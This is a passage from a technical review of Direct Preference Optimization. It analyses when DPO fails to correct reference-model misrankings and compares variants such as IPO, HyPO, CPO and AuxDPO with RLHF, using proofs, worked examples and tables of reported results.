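The proof is short. Let $\delta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ be the policy's own lead for the preferred answer, so that a correct ranking means $\delta\ge 0$. The implicit reward margin is $\beta(\delta+c)$, and the loss on the pair is therefore

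$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta+c)\big).$$

Because $-\log\sigma$ is strictly decreasing and $\beta$ is positive, $\mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ exactly when $\delta+c\ge c$, that is, when $\delta\ge 0$.

In the running example the reference model is wrong by 20 nats and $\beta=0.1$, so the loss has to fall from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(2)\approx0.127$. At the margin of +0.8 that training reached in that example, the loss is 0.371. It has covered more than half the distance, and the ranking is still wrong. The threshold varies enormously with $c$ and $\beta$:

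| Reference model's error $c$ | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.688 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| 5 nats | 0.668 | 0.474 | 0.0067 |
| 20 nats | 0.598 | 0.127 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 nats | 0.474 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 nats | 0.313 | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 450 nats | 0.011 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹⁶ |

The left-hand column looks easy partly because of the units. The policy has to shift the pair by $c$ nats to correct it, whatever $\beta$ is, and a small $\beta$ makes the loss less sensitive to each nat. A small $\beta$ does help at the exact optimum, where the policy's shift grows as $\beta$ shrinks, but a run that stops after one epoch may be far from the optimum.

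The theorem also covers pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, for which $c$ is negative. If the reference model favors the preferred answer by 20 nats and $\beta=0.1$, the loss can rise to 2.13 before the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. A correct ranking can therefore survive a rise in the loss, just as a wrong ranking can survive a fall. This fits Chen and colleagues' plot of each pair's loss against $c$ at the best checkpoint, in which most of the pairs that the policy ranked correctly were ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

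The theorem gives the loss value that corresponds to a ranking but does not establish whether gradient descent will reach it. It therefore does not prove Chen and colleagues' interpretation that even mild errors in the reference model can make correction "virtually impossible". At $\beta=0.1$, correcting an error of 1 nat requires the loss to fall only from 0.693 to 0.644, though an error of 100 nats requires it to fall almost to zero. How many rankings DPO can correct thus depends on how large the reference model's errors are in the data and how far the policy moves before training stops.

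### The same problem under IPO

IPO (identity preference optimisation) is a related method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\delta+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ has roughly the same role as $\beta$. The loss is zero when the policy has shifted the pair by exactly $1/(2\tau)$ nats, and it rises if the policy shifts the pair further. This target is the same for every pair, however wrong the reference model was. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 nats, so a policy with zero loss on the example pair still ranks it wrongly by 15 nats. At $\tau=0.01$ the target is 50 nats, so a policy with zero loss ranks the pair correctly by 30 nats.

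Chen and colleagues prove that zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking if $c$ is greater than $1/(2\tau)$, and that any loss up to $(1/(2\tau)-c)^2$ guarantees a right one if $c$ is smaller. In the example at $\tau=0.01$, the ranking is guaranteed to be right once the loss falls from 2,500 to 900.

DPO has no such ceiling when each pair has a single label, as in HH-RLHF. Its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so in principle enough training would correct every pair in the training set. One suggestion is for IPO to use a margin that depends on the reference model's error on each pair.

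### Which pairs are hard

The quantity $c$ can be computed before any training, so finding difficult pairs takes little compute. Chen and colleagues give several examples from the Pythia runs, with the loss at the best checkpoint averaged over three seeds. They observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that the preferred answer in an easy pair is usually clearly better.

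In the hardest example, a user has been asking about VPN services and says they will check a review site. The preferred answer is about 150 words of further advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 458 nats higher, and most of that gap must come from length. The label is also debatable, because many people would find "You're welcome" a perfectly good reply. A pair like this is weak evidence of whether the model can recognise quality, and averaging log-probability per token might well rank the two answers differently.

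The losses on these pairs are more surprising than the gaps:

| Pair | Error $c$ | Loss after training | Matching margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN advice | 457.6 | 3.05 | −3.0 |
| Bath toys | 423.4 | 2.2 | −2.1 |
| Brainwashing | 418.7 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

All three losses are above 0.693, so training made these pairs worse and the implicit reward ranks them wrongly too. The gradient weight on a pair equals $1-e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, which is 0.95 for the VPN pair, close to the maximum of 1. A weakening gradient therefore can't explain why that pair got worse, and the updates from other pairs must have outweighed that pair's own.

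Differences in answer length might explain why some wrong rankings stay wrong, though this is a guess that the runs don't test. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers. If training lowered the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats, a 180-token answer would lose 18 nats and a three-token answer would lose 0.3, so the longer answer would fall behind even if nothing in the data favored the shorter one.

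Of the three examples that Chen and colleagues call easy to flip, where $c$ is below half a nat, two end with losses of 0.19 and 0.16, well past the threshold at any $\beta$ up to 1. The third has $c=0.26$ and ends with a loss of 0.86, so on average training moved it the wrong way. Its preferred answer to a user who wants to put heavy things inside a piano is to "call it a dumpster fire piano", so the example may be mislabelled.

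One of the easy pairs can't be right as printed. The reference model supposedly favours the preferred answer by 676 nats over the reply "What is a twice-baked potato?", which has perhaps ten tokens. Their log-probabilities would have to average below −65. The examples are useful illustrations but weak evidence.

### Early stopping

The simplest explanation for the uncorrected rankings is that training ended too soon. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs did rise in later epochs, once the models overfitted, which partly supports this explanation. Neither the loss nor the models' size makes correction impossible.

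But the validation loss was rising by then, so the extra corrections probably came from memorising individual pairs. Training longer would improve the score on the training set without teaching the model preferences that carry over to new questions. The stopping point explains why the measured accuracy is so far below what the idealized formula predicts, but not why one pass over the data moves the policy so little relative to the reference model's errors.

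### A loss that measures improvement

A second explanation is that DPO measures each pair relative to the reference model, so its gradient fades once the policy has improved on the reference, whether or not the ranking is right. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the loss falls and the gradient weakens while the ranking stays wrong.

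Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by changing the loss. Their method, HyPO, is identical to DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On the other pairs, it sets $c$ to zero, so the loss depends only on the policy's own lead. The policy then ranks each of these pairs correctly once the loss on that pair falls below 0.693, and the gradient weight stays above 0.5 until that happens.

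They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each method, from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and with the same settings. On held-out pairs, the policy's ranking accuracy was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. Adding a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer gave only 56.3%. This is better evidence than the theorem for blaming the reference term, because it compares two training runs that differ in that term alone. (Chen and colleagues also rescaled the term, mainly to study its effect on the text that models write.)

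Even after the 4.5-point improvement, about 40% of the pairs are still ranked wrong. The gradient also can't have faded much for small errors in this experiment, which used $\beta=0.01$. As the policy corrects a 20-nat error, the pair's gradient weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. For a 200-nat error, it falls from 0.50 to 0.12. HyPO starts a pair with a 200-nat error at a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.50, so much of its benefit may come from extra emphasis on pairs with very large errors.

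*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the answer the reference model produces by picking the most likely token at each step, but only while the policy still prefers the rejected answer in the pair. Both methods make the loss depend on the actual ranking given by the policy or the reference model, which it otherwise does not.

### Noisy labels

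Some rankings that stay wrong may count as wrong only because the label is bad. HH-RLHF has one annotator per pair, and single annotators often disagree with the majority. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that wrongly labelled pairs are likely to get DPO's strongest updates, because on those pairs the policy favours the chosen response less strongly than the reference model does. This would be consistent with the piano pair.

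But label noise is unlikely to explain most of the failure. The reference models rank HH-RLHF pairs at about chance on raw probability, so the pairs they get wrong should contain roughly the same share of bad labels as the pairs they get right. If a third of the labels were bad, about two-thirds of the wrong rankings would still be worth correcting, but DPO corrected less than a tenth of all the wrong rankings.

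Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested the noise explanation more directly. They recorded when the implicit reward margin on each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. Across ten runs for each of four models, with different training subsets, the pairs crossed this threshold in much the same order. They then trained Mistral 7B on a smaller, cleaner dataset sorted from easy to hard, with the labels of the hardest 40% flipped. Flipping should have helped if those labels were mostly wrong, but the model's answers got worse during the hard part of the data, just as they had with the original labels.

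The flipping test rules out that most hard pairs are mislabelled, but a quarter of them could be, since flipping would then spoil three correct labels for every wrong one it fixed. A consistent order across runs doesn't exclude noise either, because a wrong label is wrong in every run. Gao and colleagues' explanation is that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In their experiments with Qwen 2.5, the best results came from training on the easiest 64% of the data for a 3B model and the easiest 81% for a 14B model, which is hard to explain by noise alone. But they measure difficulty by the DPO loss on held-out pairs, so a pair can count as easy while the policy still ranks it wrongly.

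### Whether to push harder on the wrong pairs

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. It gives these pairs less weight by multiplying the loss on each pair by a factor that shrinks when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. An automatic judge preferred answers from models trained this way more often than answers from DPO models. A version that emphasised the misranked pairs instead did worse than DPO.

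The unsuccessful version reduces the gradient more strongly than the successful one. The successful version reduces it by about a quarter on a pair to which the implicit reward assigns a 5% chance of the right preference, while the unsuccessful version reduces it by about four-fifths on a pair at 90%. The unsuccessful version's poor result may come from the weaker gradient on pairs the model had already learned, rather than from the emphasis on the others.

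FocalPO conflicts only partly with HyPO, which gains by pushing harder on misranked pairs. Liu and colleagues mean pairs that the implicit reward misranks, whereas Chen and colleagues counted pairs that the policy misranks. In the running example, where the margin is +0.8, FocalPO treats the pair as correct, while HyPO treats it as still needing correction. Both the implicit reward and the policy misrank the VPN pair, so the two methods do conflict there. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a label is bad and the reference model is right to disagree with it.

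### How far the result extends

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single training dataset is a limitation and that their analysis describes behaviour only on training data. They trained their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, for one epoch. The threshold theorem holds for any model and dataset, but it does not imply the figure of less than 10%, which could change with larger models or smaller reference errors.

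The source of the answers probably matters a lot. Other models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so the models in these runs had to learn from text unlike their own. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compares the original UltraFeedback answers with the trained model's own answers to the same prompts, written before that training. With the model's own answers, the reference model's log-ratios were closer to zero on average and less spread out, so there were fewer of the huge errors that DPO can't correct. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend stronger reference models and training on fresh answers from the policy. But a stronger reference model solves only part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama 3 8B already trained with SimPO gave the rejected answer the higher raw probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback training pairs.

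## Two theoretical cases in which DPO's best solution still misranks

Even a policy that minimises the DPO loss exactly, on unlimited preference data, can give a rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. This can happen when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly for the reward to outweigh, or when the policy isn't flexible enough to express the rewards behind the preferences. Researchers have used both cases to argue that DPO is not equivalent to RLHF. The reference model can cause wrong rankings, but this doesn't make the two methods different. The argument from limited flexibility is sound, but hard to apply to large networks.

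### A reference model that is too wrong

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO depends on an assumption that earlier work had overlooked: the optimal RLHF policy must itself rank every preference pair correctly. As before, let $\delta$ be the policy's lead for the preferred answer in nats and $c$ the reference model's lead for the rejected one. Let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in reward, which is positive. The formula for the optimal policy's odds then gives

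$$\delta^*=-c+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if the reference model's log-ratio, $-c$, exceeds $-\Delta r/\beta$. According to the main theorem of Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair in the dataset.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, they found that the condition failed on 45.5% of pairs in a dataset based on UltraFeedback. That is close to the share of pairs the reference model misranks, because the average reward correction $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20 nats, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats. But a correction of 0.20 nats implies an average reward difference of 0.02, at which annotators would choose the preferred answer only 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale.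 If 75% of raters agreed on every pair and the reference log-ratios followed a normal distribution, the condition would fail on about 37% of pairs. With 90% agreement, it would fail on about 28%.

Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies with $-c<\delta<0$. The policy in the running example is in this space, since training reduced its error from 20 nats to 12. They prove that the space is non-empty when their condition fails, but it is non-empty for every pair the reference model misranks, however large the reward difference. When the condition fails, the RLHF optimum usually lies in this space too, because $\delta^*$ is above $-c$ but below zero.

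They also argue that policies get trapped there because DPO's gradient weakens as $\delta$ approaches zero. The effect depends on the size of the error. Suppose each pair's log-ratio could move independently, at a speed proportional to its gradient weight. At $\beta=0.1$, correcting an error of 20 nats would take 2.1 times as long as it would at the initial speed, compared with 15 times as long for 50 nats and about 1,100 times as long for 100 nats. "Trapped" fairly describes the largest errors, although the gradient never reaches zero. For moderate errors, the weaker gradient only slows the correction.

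### DPO as margin ranking

The same argument has a geometric version. A margin ranking loss, $\max(0,\,m-\delta)$, penalises a policy until its lead for the preferred answer reaches a target $m$. Yang and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows without limit, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches

$$\max(0,\,-c-\delta).$$

The target is therefore the reference model's log-ratio, which is negative when the reference model misranks the pair. In the running example, the target is −20, and a policy with a log-ratio of −12 is already above it.

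This limit clearly illustrates a loss that measures improvement on the reference model, but it describes actual training less well. At the start of training, $\delta$ equals $-c$ for every pair, so the limiting loss is already zero and changing the policy cannot lower it. At $\beta=0.1$, the real loss bends gradually over tens of nats and keeps falling well beyond the target. Comparing DPO with RLHF in this limit is also unfair to DPO, because $\Delta r/\beta$ vanishes as $\beta$ grows and the RLHF optimum becomes the reference model itself.

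### Does the equivalence fail?

DPO's derivation replaces the reward difference $\Delta r$ with $\beta(\delta^*+c)$. This substitution is a rearrangement of the formula above, and it holds whether $\delta^*$ is positive or negative. In the main text, Yang and colleagues describe it as valid only when the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly, but they concede in an appendix that it works for either sign. There they base the claim instead on the DPO loss, which always falls as $\delta$ rises. DPO therefore pushes $\delta$ towards infinity, while RLHF stops at a finite value that may be negative.

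That difference is real, but it comes from the labels and not from the reference model. Take two pairs at $\beta=0.1$, with 75% of raters preferring the better answer in each. The condition holds for the pair with an error of 5 nats and fails for the pair with an error of 20. The table gives the lead for the preferred answer at the optimum:

| Method and labels | Reference wrong by 5 nats | Reference wrong by 20 nats |
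|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | +6 | −9 |
| DPO, labels split 75 to 25 | +6 | −9 |
| DPO, all labels favour the better answer | No finite optimum | No finite optimum |

DPO and RLHF agree on both pairs when the labels reflect the raters' true split, but DPO has no finite optimum for either pair when every label favours the same answer. In their proof, Yang and colleagues use true preference probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but one-sided labels to show that they disagree when it fails. The step that improves on the RLHF optimum doesn't rely on the condition failing, so it would work just as well on a pair that the reference model ranks correctly.

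Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove the equivalence without any condition on the reference model's rankings. They require only that the reward model can express the true reward and that the policy can express the optimal policy. The equivalence still holds in the case described by Yang and colleagues, but the optimal policy does not rank every pair correctly. RLHF does not guarantee that it will, because its KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

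One-sided labels help DPO here, because enough training of a flexible policy would correct the pairs that RLHF leaves misranked. The risk of training getting stuck can therefore explain wrong rankings, but the pull of implicit reward margins towards infinity cannot.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix that RLHF misranks the same pairs. They regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model, and they criticise DPO for hiding it. They argue that an RLHF developer can trace the problem to a strong KL penalty or a poor reward model and adjust either, while a DPO developer sees only a falling loss. Their point about monitoring is fair, because neither the loss nor the usual accuracy log shows the policy's own rankings. But a DPO developer can adjust the same $\beta$, and an RLHF run doesn't normally show how the policy ranks a fixed pair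 either.

### Constrained Preference Optimization

Anyone who wants correct rankings regardless of the reference model has to change the objective. Yang and colleagues do this with Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a bonus of $\gamma$ times the average $\delta$ over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(\delta+c)-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

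With the subtracted term, the loss becomes small only after a larger improvement. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the optimum of this loss provably ranks every pair in the dataset correctly.

The formula, taken literally, is unusable on long answers. In the running example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120, so with their setting of $\gamma=0.25$ the subtracted term would be about $3\times10^{51}$. Every pair would get the maximum gradient weight of 1, which amounts to removing DPO's weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting produced degenerate text.

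A working implementation presumably uses something like the average probability per token. With the averages from the earlier length example, the subtracted term would be a reasonable 1.7. The pair's gradient weight would start at 0.85, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and would still be 0.43 when the ranking flips, compared with 0.12.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts:

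| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

The gain over DPO on Arena-Hard is probably real, since the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap, though they come close. The AlpacaEval gain is small and may be overstated, because $\gamma=0.25$ was the best of seven values on that same benchmark.

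CPO's advantage over DPO was much larger when the reference model was deliberately damaged. The researchers fine-tuned the reference model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%, against 28%, 27% and 24% for CPO. The share of training pairs in the undesirable space rose early in these runs and then fell, and it fell further under CPO. This is good evidence that DPO depends on its reference model in practice, regardless of how one judges the equivalence theorem.

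A simpler baseline raises every negative target to zero, which gives the same loss as HyPO. In one comparison on AlpacaEval 2, it reached 23.9% and CPO reached 34.0%. These figures and those for the damaged reference models come from a newer judge, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter variant of CPO that in effect raises every low target to a chosen positive lead, but they have not yet tested it.

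### A policy that is too narrow

DPO fits a reward function to preference data, but the function must be one that the policy can express as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes the trained policy as a byproduct of fitting a reward model from a restricted class. The original derivation avoids this restriction by assuming that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and a change that makes one answer more probable also changes the probabilities of others.

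Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when the true reward lies outside the class, a situation that statisticians call misspecification. For any two answers, let $p$ be the true probability that a rater prefers one of them and $\hat p$ the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With unlimited data, the DPO loss on the pair is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. Minimising the total loss therefore means minimising

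$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the dataset compares those two answers. If the class contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts make no difference. If it doesn't, DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and the counts determine which pairs lose out.

Their example has one prompt and three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities in the proportions $e^{-\theta}:e^{\theta}:1$. Training starts from the reference model at $\theta=0$, where all three answers are equally likely. The reference model therefore never gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one, and Yang and colleagues' condition holds for every pair.

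The implicit reward of the best answer is $-\beta\theta$, that of the middle answer is $\beta\theta$ and that of the worst is 0, apart from a shared constant. Each comparison needs a different value of $\beta\theta$ for a perfect fit:

| Comparison | True reward difference | Value of $\beta\theta$ that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 1 | −0.5 |
| Best and worst | 2 | −2 |
| Middle and worst | 1 | +1 |

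With ten comparisons of each kind, DPO settles at $\theta=-0.43$, which raises the best answer's probability from 33% to 48% and the average reward from 1.00 to 1.17. With 50 comparisons of the middle and worst answers and five of each other kind, DPO settles at $\theta=0.40$. The best answer's probability then falls to 21%, below that of both other answers, and the average reward falls to 0.90. If the two comparisons involving the best answer are equally common, $\theta$ becomes positive once comparisons of the middle and worst answers are about 3.6 times as common as each of them.

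More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses exact preference probabilities and finds the exact minimum. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the drop in average reward, since its optimum can't have a lower average reward than its starting point. But it couldn't rank all three pairs correctly either, because the worst answer's probability always lies between the other two. Every value of $\theta$ misranks at least one pair, except zero, where all three answers are tied.

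### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues base their remedy on how RLHF works with the same narrow policy when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. Some changes to the reward then do not affect the policy RLHF produces. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle answers has no effect, because $\theta$ can only raise one of them at the other's expense. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 can therefore be split into 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can express with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which do not affect RLHF.

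Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward and restricts the offsets to changes that would not affect RLHF. The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, so all three comparisons fit exactly, whatever their counts. AuxDPO reached $\theta=-0.50$ and an average reward of 1.20 on both datasets. Gopalan and colleagues write that it preserves the correct order, but it gives the worst answer a probability of 30% and the middle one 19%, which is unavoidable with such a narrow policy.

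The example also shows the limits of the large-$\beta$ approximation. The reported DPO results match $\beta=1$, where the exact RLHF optimum is near $\theta=-1.0$, with an average reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO moves the policy toward that optimum but only half as far as needed. Typical DPO runs use $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, where the theory does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate.

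AuxDPO nevertheless did well on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested whether the policy scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Relative to its starting accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO, while Qwen3 0.6B got 8% worse with DPO and 18% better with AuxDPO. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Llama's own answers were correct 25% of the time before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. A 12-point gain over DPO is surprisingly large for training on chat preferences, and it may have little to do with a better-fitted reward.

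### Are large networks too narrow?

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so its class of implicit rewards can't contain every reward function, but the class can still be broad enough for the training data. The UltraFeedback version in these experiments has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 answers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion trainable parameters, so small changes to the network can probably produce almost any set of rewards on the training answers. An experiment with random labels, covered later, also suggests that the class of implicit rewards is too rich rather than too narrow.

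AuxDPO requires offsets that leave the RLHF solution unchanged. If the network can fit any rewards on the training answers, only a zero offset meets this requirement, and exact AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The large-model version enforces the requirement only approximately, one batch at a time, and includes a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Its offsets may therefore let the model avoid fitting every label closely, which could help for reasons unrelated to misspecification.

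The theory is more plausible when developers train only a small part of a network. Gopalan and colleagues tested this by unfreezing only the last layer or adding a small set of trainable weights to it, and reported that AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO in both settings. They also found larger gains on unfamiliar data than on data like the training set. The theory doesn't directly predict this difference, since it concerns how well the model fits the comparisons in the dataset.

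### When RLHF or DPO wins

Shi and colleagues extend the comparison to cases where the reward model is also too limited. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each method by its final average reward minus the KL penalty. They also consider online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs written by the current policy.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Outcome |
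|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better; online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; if both can express the same rewards they are equal, and online DPO can beat both |

DPO does better in the third row because it skips the reward model. RLHF loses information if its reward model can't represent the preferences, and optimising the policy afterwards doesn't recover it.

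For the second row, Shi and colleagues use nearly the same three-answer policy as Gopalan and colleagues, but with two equally good answers worth $r$ and a bad one worth 0. The policy can raise the probability of one good answer only by lowering that of the other, so the comparisons with the bad answer cancel out and DPO stays at the uniform distribution. Favouring either good answer would take probability away from the bad one, and a short calculation shows that this improves the RLHF objective once $r$ exceeds $3\beta$.

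The example also shows that a policy can have a higher average reward but lower ranking accuracy, as RLHF does here compared with DPO. When RLHF moves probability to one good answer, the other good answer falls below the bad one, so the policy misranks that pair. DPO's uniform policy leaves every pair tied, and Chen and colleagues' definition counts ties as correct.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO beat RLHF when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which they attribute to the especially limited reward model. The results fit the theory, but because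 the researchers imposed the limitations themselves, the experiments don't show which row of the table describes an ordinary large model. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments were small.

### Learning the reward from limited data

Even if the reward model and the policy can both represent the functions they need to learn, DPO may need more data than training an explicit reward model. An explicit reward model scores a complete answer, so it only has to learn the reward. A policy generates one token at a time, and the best probability for an early token depends on the rewards of all the continuations that could follow, weighted by how likely they are under the reference model. DPO therefore has to learn a more complicated function that combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities.

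Shi and colleagues analyze a task in which an answer has two tokens. The first token has $d$ measurable features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. A reward model can benefit from this sparsity, but DPO's target also depends on the value of possible continuations, which involves many more features. They prove that, with $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$.

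With $d=4{,}096$, $k=10$ and 10,000 pairs, and ignoring constants, these expressions come to 0.09 for the reward model and 0.41 for DPO. But DPO's expression, $d/n$, shrinks faster as the number of pairs grows, and the two are equal at about 200,000 pairs. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage for the reward model only when there are fewer pairs than that.

The theorem also depends on how the reward model learns. Its proof uses a penalty that favours solutions with few active features, and the standard reward-model loss doesn't include this penalty. The proof also assumes linear models with fixed features, whereas a large network learns its features during training. The theorem shows that learning the reward separately can save data, but not that ordinary RLHF will do so.

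In a test with GPT-2 Large, Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for general quality or safety. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data, and the explicit models did better than the implicit ones as the number of pairs fell. This result agrees with the theorem, but the two kinds of model also compute their rewards differently, which could produce the same gap even if the true reward depended on every feature.

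## Whether models that rank answers better also write better answers

People use language models mainly to write, so how a model ranks two answers it didn't write may not matter. In the running example, swapping the trained policy's two log-probabilities, −115 and −103, would correct the ranking but change the chance of either answer appearing by less than one in $10^{44}$. In principle, doing the same for every misranked pair in a dataset would raise ranking accuracy to 100% without visibly changing the model's text.

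Real training can't make such isolated changes, because every update to the network affects many answers at once. Better rankings might therefore come with better writing, but only experiments can show whether they do. Chen and colleagues decline to recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and point out that a model could learn to classify preference data well without writing good text. In their experiments, the two abilities improved together at first and then diverged.

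### Two tests on Pythia 2.8B

In the first test, Chen and colleagues followed a single DPO run on HH-RLHF, with the same settings as in their ranking-flip experiment. At successive checkpoints, they measured ranking accuracy and had the model answer 500 prompts from the training data. They used AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge to compare these answers with the reference model's, then plotted ranking accuracy and the judge's results against the distance between the model's current and starting weights.

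Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in the run, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training and test loss were both still falling at that point, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have seen no reason to stop.

For the second test, they trained a series of models with a modified loss that scales the reference term by a factor $\gamma$:

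$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta+\gamma c)\big).$$

As before, $\delta$ is the policy's lead for the preferred answer and $c$ is the reference model's lead for the rejected one. Ordinary DPO has $\gamma=1$, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model from the loss. For the example pair, with $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor has these effects:

| $\gamma$ | Gradient weight at the start | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
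|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

A small $\gamma$ therefore makes wrong rankings much easier to correct. Chen and colleagues trained models at nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 and compared the best model at each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, where the reference model has more influence than in ordinary DPO. As in the first test, the two measures moved in opposite directions once the weights were far from their initial values.

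These results show less than the word "anti-correlated" suggests. They essentially show that the win rate peaks while ranking accuracy is still rising, so the two correlate before the peak and anti-correlate after it. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and the results cover only models with 2.8 billion parameters. Crowd workers provided the labels and GPT-4 judged the win rates, so some of the divergence could reflect differences between their judgments.

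Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margin far from the reference model damages writing abilities acquired in pretraining. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, report evidence consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 corrected solutions to maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning steadily lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Neither DPO nor training on the same solutions with the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$ did so. In both losses, the gradient shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model. The shrinking gradient that leaves rankings uncorrected in DPO may therefore also protect the model's other abilities.

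SimPO has no reference term and still had a higher win rate than DPO, so a model doesn't need one to write well. Changing $\gamma$ also changes how far the weights move, so the $\gamma$ test can't separate the effect of the reference term from the effect of that distance.

### Implicit reward accuracy against win rate

Implicit reward accuracy, which training software normally reports, is no better a predictor of how well a model writes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss) and seven values of $\beta$ for each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

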